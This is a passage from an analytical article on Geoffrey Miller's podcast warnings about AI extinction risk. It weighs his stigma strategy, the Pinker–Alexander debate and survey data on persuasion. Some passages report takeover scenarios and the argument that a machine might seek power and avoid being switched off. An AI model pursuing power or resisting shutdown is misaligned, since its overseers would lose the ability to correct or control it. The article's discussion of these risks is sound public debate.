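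Miller introduced the text by saying that AI should be "a human issue, not a partisan issue". Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong user, had expected to welcome an attempt to reach conservatives but thought much of the talk demonized everyone involved in AI, including people who work on its safety. Miller had listed Rationalists, the online movement around LessWrong, among the groups that look to ASI as a new god. Sotala feared that anyone the talk persuaded would then ignore the people who know most about the risks. Miller replied that technical safety work would not slow AI down and often serves as public relations for the companies.

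Sotala also warned that liberals who heard conservatives attack AI as a left-wing project might start to support it. Miller said he was only adapting his message to his audience. He could tell conservatives that AI threatens marriage and still make a different case to liberals, but telling conservatives that their "political enemies" are building AI makes liberals part of the problem. If only half the country accepted the stigma, AI researchers would still have plenty of friends, employers and investors.

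### Has public disapproval slowed AI?

Miller's prediction runs until 2043, so it could still come true. He told the conference that about a quarter of the public thinks ASI could cause human extinction this century. That is a lot of people, but worrying about AI isn't the same as stigmatizing it. Psychologists call the change from disliking something to thinking it morally wrong "moralization." Someone who is only worried about AI may relax when it seems safe, while someone who thinks it's morally wrong may oppose it anyway. Polls about fear don't measure this difference.

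Smoking shows how slow the change can be. In the United States, the share of adults who smoke fell from more than 40% in the mid-1960s to less than 12% in the early 2020s. Stigma helped, but so did taxes, indoor smoking bans and the evidence about cancer. Even so, the decline took more than half a century, compared with the 20 years in Miller's forecast.

On 8 October 2026, in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies. This is the closest thing so far to Miller's plan for cutting off talent. The appeal carries weight because Bengio is one of the pioneers of deep learning. However, it is aimed at people who already worry about safety, and it asks them to act on their own values rather than shaming them.

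Some researchers had already quit in protest. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that the company had put new products ahead of safety. This was a moral protest, but his stated reason was the company's priorities, not pressure from friends or neighbors. Departures like this may also do little to slow AGI. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, later that month. If the most worried people leave the industry first, the companies lose some of the staff most likely to object from inside.

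In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Public alarm may have made the decision easier, but a company worried about its own models would have had the same reasons to delay even if nobody had called its staff evil.

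The effect was also small. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the training delay. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It would take nearly 150 such delays to gain one year, and Miller is asking for decades.

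## What difference does it make that the warning came from a psychologist?

Miller's moral backlash would need millions of ordinary people, few of whom read the EA Forum. Modern Wisdom reaches far more of them. According to Everything-PR's *Chris Williamson PR* (2026), the show's YouTube channel had 4.51 million subscribers and about 1.32 billion views on 14 November 2026. Williamson says the show was the eighth biggest podcast in the world on Spotify's yearly ranking.

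### Who could have heard Miller?

Those figures date from more than three years after Miller's second episode. The channel gained about half a million subscribers in 2026 alone, so it was probably much smaller in July 2023. Dividing the views by the show's roughly 1,100 episodes gives an average of about 1.2 million, but a few very popular episodes could account for much of that, and the average leaves out podcast-app listeners. It is unclear how many people played either of Miller's episodes, or how many who played the first were still listening when existential risk came up near the end.

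The make-up of the audience is also uncertain. The podcast database Rephonic lists relationships, masculinity, evolutionary psychology and AI among *Modern Wisdom*'s topics. Six consecutive episodes from April 2024 covered young men's politics, true crime, therapy, productivity, building muscle and emotional detachment. These topics suggest a mostly male audience, but that is a guess.

Better figures exist for *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a larger American show of long interviews. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) found that men account for 83% of the time people spend on the show. People aged 19 to 28 account for only 17% of that time, so its audience is mostly older, even though it is famous for its young male fans.

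### A familiar guest

Someone who would never choose an episode about AI might still have heard about existential risk in February 2022, because it came up in a conversation about dating. The 2023 episode had AI in its title, so people with no interest in the subject could skip it. But anyone who had liked Miller's dating advice had a reason to try it, though many may have forgotten him in the seventeen months between the episodes.

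Miller also explains the danger with little reference to computing. A listener who has never heard of a neural network can follow him when he says that parents can barely align their own children. The comparison makes the problem easy to picture, but it is weak evidence of how hard alignment will be, because children and AI systems learn in very different ways.

Trust in the host may have helped too. Podnews' *Podcast hosts are your friends* (2026) reports a survey in which fans trusted their favorite creators at least as much as their own friends. Wondery, a podcast company with an obvious interest in that result, paid for the survey, which asked about creators rather than their guests. But Williamson had given Miller some of his own credibility by announcing that the two would dedicate their lives to existential risk.

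### Where Miller's expertise runs out

The drawback is that listeners who trust Miller on courtship may also trust him on AI. He does not build or test current AI systems, and being right about courtship would not make him right about inner alignment. In a long conversation, listeners may not notice when he moves from one subject to the other.

| Miller's claim | What could test it |
|---|---|
| Losing work to AI would cost people self-esteem, meaning and attraction | Psychology, especially studies of people who lost their jobs |
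| Disgust at one use of AI would spread to its makers | Psychology, especially research on moral disgust |
| AI developers would give in to money or blackmail | Psychology, and the record of people in similar positions |
| An AGI could work 1,000 times faster than a person | Timing AI systems on whole tasks |
| Inner alignment is unsolvable in principle | Computer science and mathematics |
| The chance of doom is about 50% | All of the above, and nobody has an agreed way to combine them |

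Miller is closest to his own research when he talks about unemployment and attraction. Some of his other claims need evidence from both psychology and tests of AI systems. He told Shapira, for example, that an ASI might be bad at solving alignment because it would lack human cultural wisdom. A psychologist can explain how people acquire such wisdom, but only tests on AI systems can show whether a model has picked it up from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a discussion at Harvard where Kestin, the moderator, raised the opposite possibility, that training on human data might help a model understand what people value.

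Miller's odds of 50% are also far higher than the typical estimate from people who do have technical training. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Their average was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

But building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them worried least. Learning about safety may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it. Either way, Miller's years of reading on the subject give his warning some credibility.

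### Steven Pinker's opposite conclusion

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and another past guest on Modern Wisdom, shares Miller's view of the mind as a product of evolution but not his view of AI. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI may well kill everyone, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He added that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

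Pinker first argues against treating intelligence as a single quantity that keeps rising from animals to people to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He pointed out that the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He also noted that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums. GPT-4 could do the sums, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

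That record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's judgment about what AI will be able to do. It isn't evidence against his point about experiments, which Miller also relies on when he doubts that an ASI would quickly cure aging.

The two psychologists' training is most relevant to motives. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces a podcast interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that it need not, because people got their urge to dominate from natural selection and a designed machine would not have to share it. The usual reply is that money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a machine might seek power without any such urge. Pinker may be right about people, but we need experiments on AI systems to find out whether the reply is right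 about machines.

Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in November with the essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with a scenario Alexander helped write, in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker dismissing Alexander's odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points". The same complaint could be made about Miller's 50%.

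Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it. So on policy, Miller is further from Alexander than Pinker is, although Miller and Alexander both take extinction seriously. A degree in psychology doesn't help a listener decide which of the three to believe, so the listener has to judge their arguments.

### The show's other guests

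William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the originators of effective altruism, also brought these subjects to Modern Wisdom. His episode, *How Long Could Humanity Continue For?* (episode 512, 13 August 2022), came out between Miller's two and gave regular listeners a chance to hear about humanity's long-term future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, appeared on Modern Wisdom in 2025 to explain why he thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone. He has worked on alignment for more than two decades and knows its technical arguments much better than Miller does, but some of his explanations were very similar to Miller's. He described a video slowed a thousandfold, in which people hardly seem to move, to show how humans might look to a fast AI.

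On an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, one reader called the interview the best they had seen him do. They liked his sharper analogies and thought Williamson had kept him from wandering. Another reader asked for any new analogies to avoid going through the whole episode, and someone replied that most came from his recent book. These readers already knew the argument, so they were good judges of how well he presented it, but their comments don't show whether it persuaded anyone new.

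Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, appeared in episode 1079 on 2 April 2026. At Google, he worried about apps that compete for people's attention. According to the transcript in StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), people inside the leading AI labs called his team in January 2023 and asked it to help warn Washington. Harris worries less than Yudkowsky about a sudden takeover and more about a few companies gaining most of the world's economic power while everyone else gradually loses their say.

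The episode's title calls Harris an "AI Expert", which overstates his expertise. He knows first-hand how technology companies manipulate attention, but he also told Williamson that AI already beats the best generals at military strategy, and a career in app design doesn't help anyone judge that. The show was more careful in 2023, when its description called Miller a professor of evolutionary psychology, which at least told listeners his field.

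Someone with technical training would not necessarily have given the same warning. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who has also been on the show, rejects the idea of superintelligence in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He blames the harm on the eccentric way a few companies are pursuing AI and thinks progress could safely continue without that approach.

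### Do warnings like this change minds?

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of either of Miller's episodes. The closest study is by Kestin and Soares, who surveyed people before and after the Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

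Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. Each chose a probability range for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and estimates changed most among people who had known least beforehand.

| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
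|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Listeners who came to Modern Wisdom for dating advice probably resemble the people in the top row, which is encouraging for Miller. But people who attend an evening talk on extinction are unusually interested in it, and more than half of this audience already put the risk at 40% or higher. They also answered right after hearing Soares, who co-wrote the study, and some may have changed their minds back within days. There was no comparison group.

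Ash and colleagues measured a longer-lasting outcome, how people vote. Joe Rogan commentates on mixed martial arts for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), and young men watch and listen to more of his show after the UFC holds an event near them. The researchers compared how young men voted in party primaries with how women and older men voted, before and after these events. When Rogan favored Bernie Sanders, in 2016 and 2020, young men moved about 1.5 percentage points towards the Democrats relative to the other groups. When he favored Donald Trump, in 2024, they moved about 2.5 points towards the Republicans.

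The change of direction is good evidence that Rogan's remarks mattered, since a liking for cage fighting would not move people towards Sanders in one election and Trump in another. Less than a tenth of his show is political, so a few remarks in a long conversation about something else may be enough to influence listeners. But Rogan's listeners hear him week after week, while Miller had 80 minutes on AI and part of an episode about dating.

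There is less evidence on whether it matters who gives the warning. In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist, but a negative message increased support for regulation. If people respond to warnings about extinction the same way, Miller's profession matters less than what he said. Warnings from famous people have not obviously done better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings since ChatGPT's launch have increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that talking to people directly about extinction may be the wrong approach.

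Many of Miller's listeners may already have thought the risk from AI was serious. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, the month of his second episode, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Miller needs many of them to go further and shun the people who build AI.
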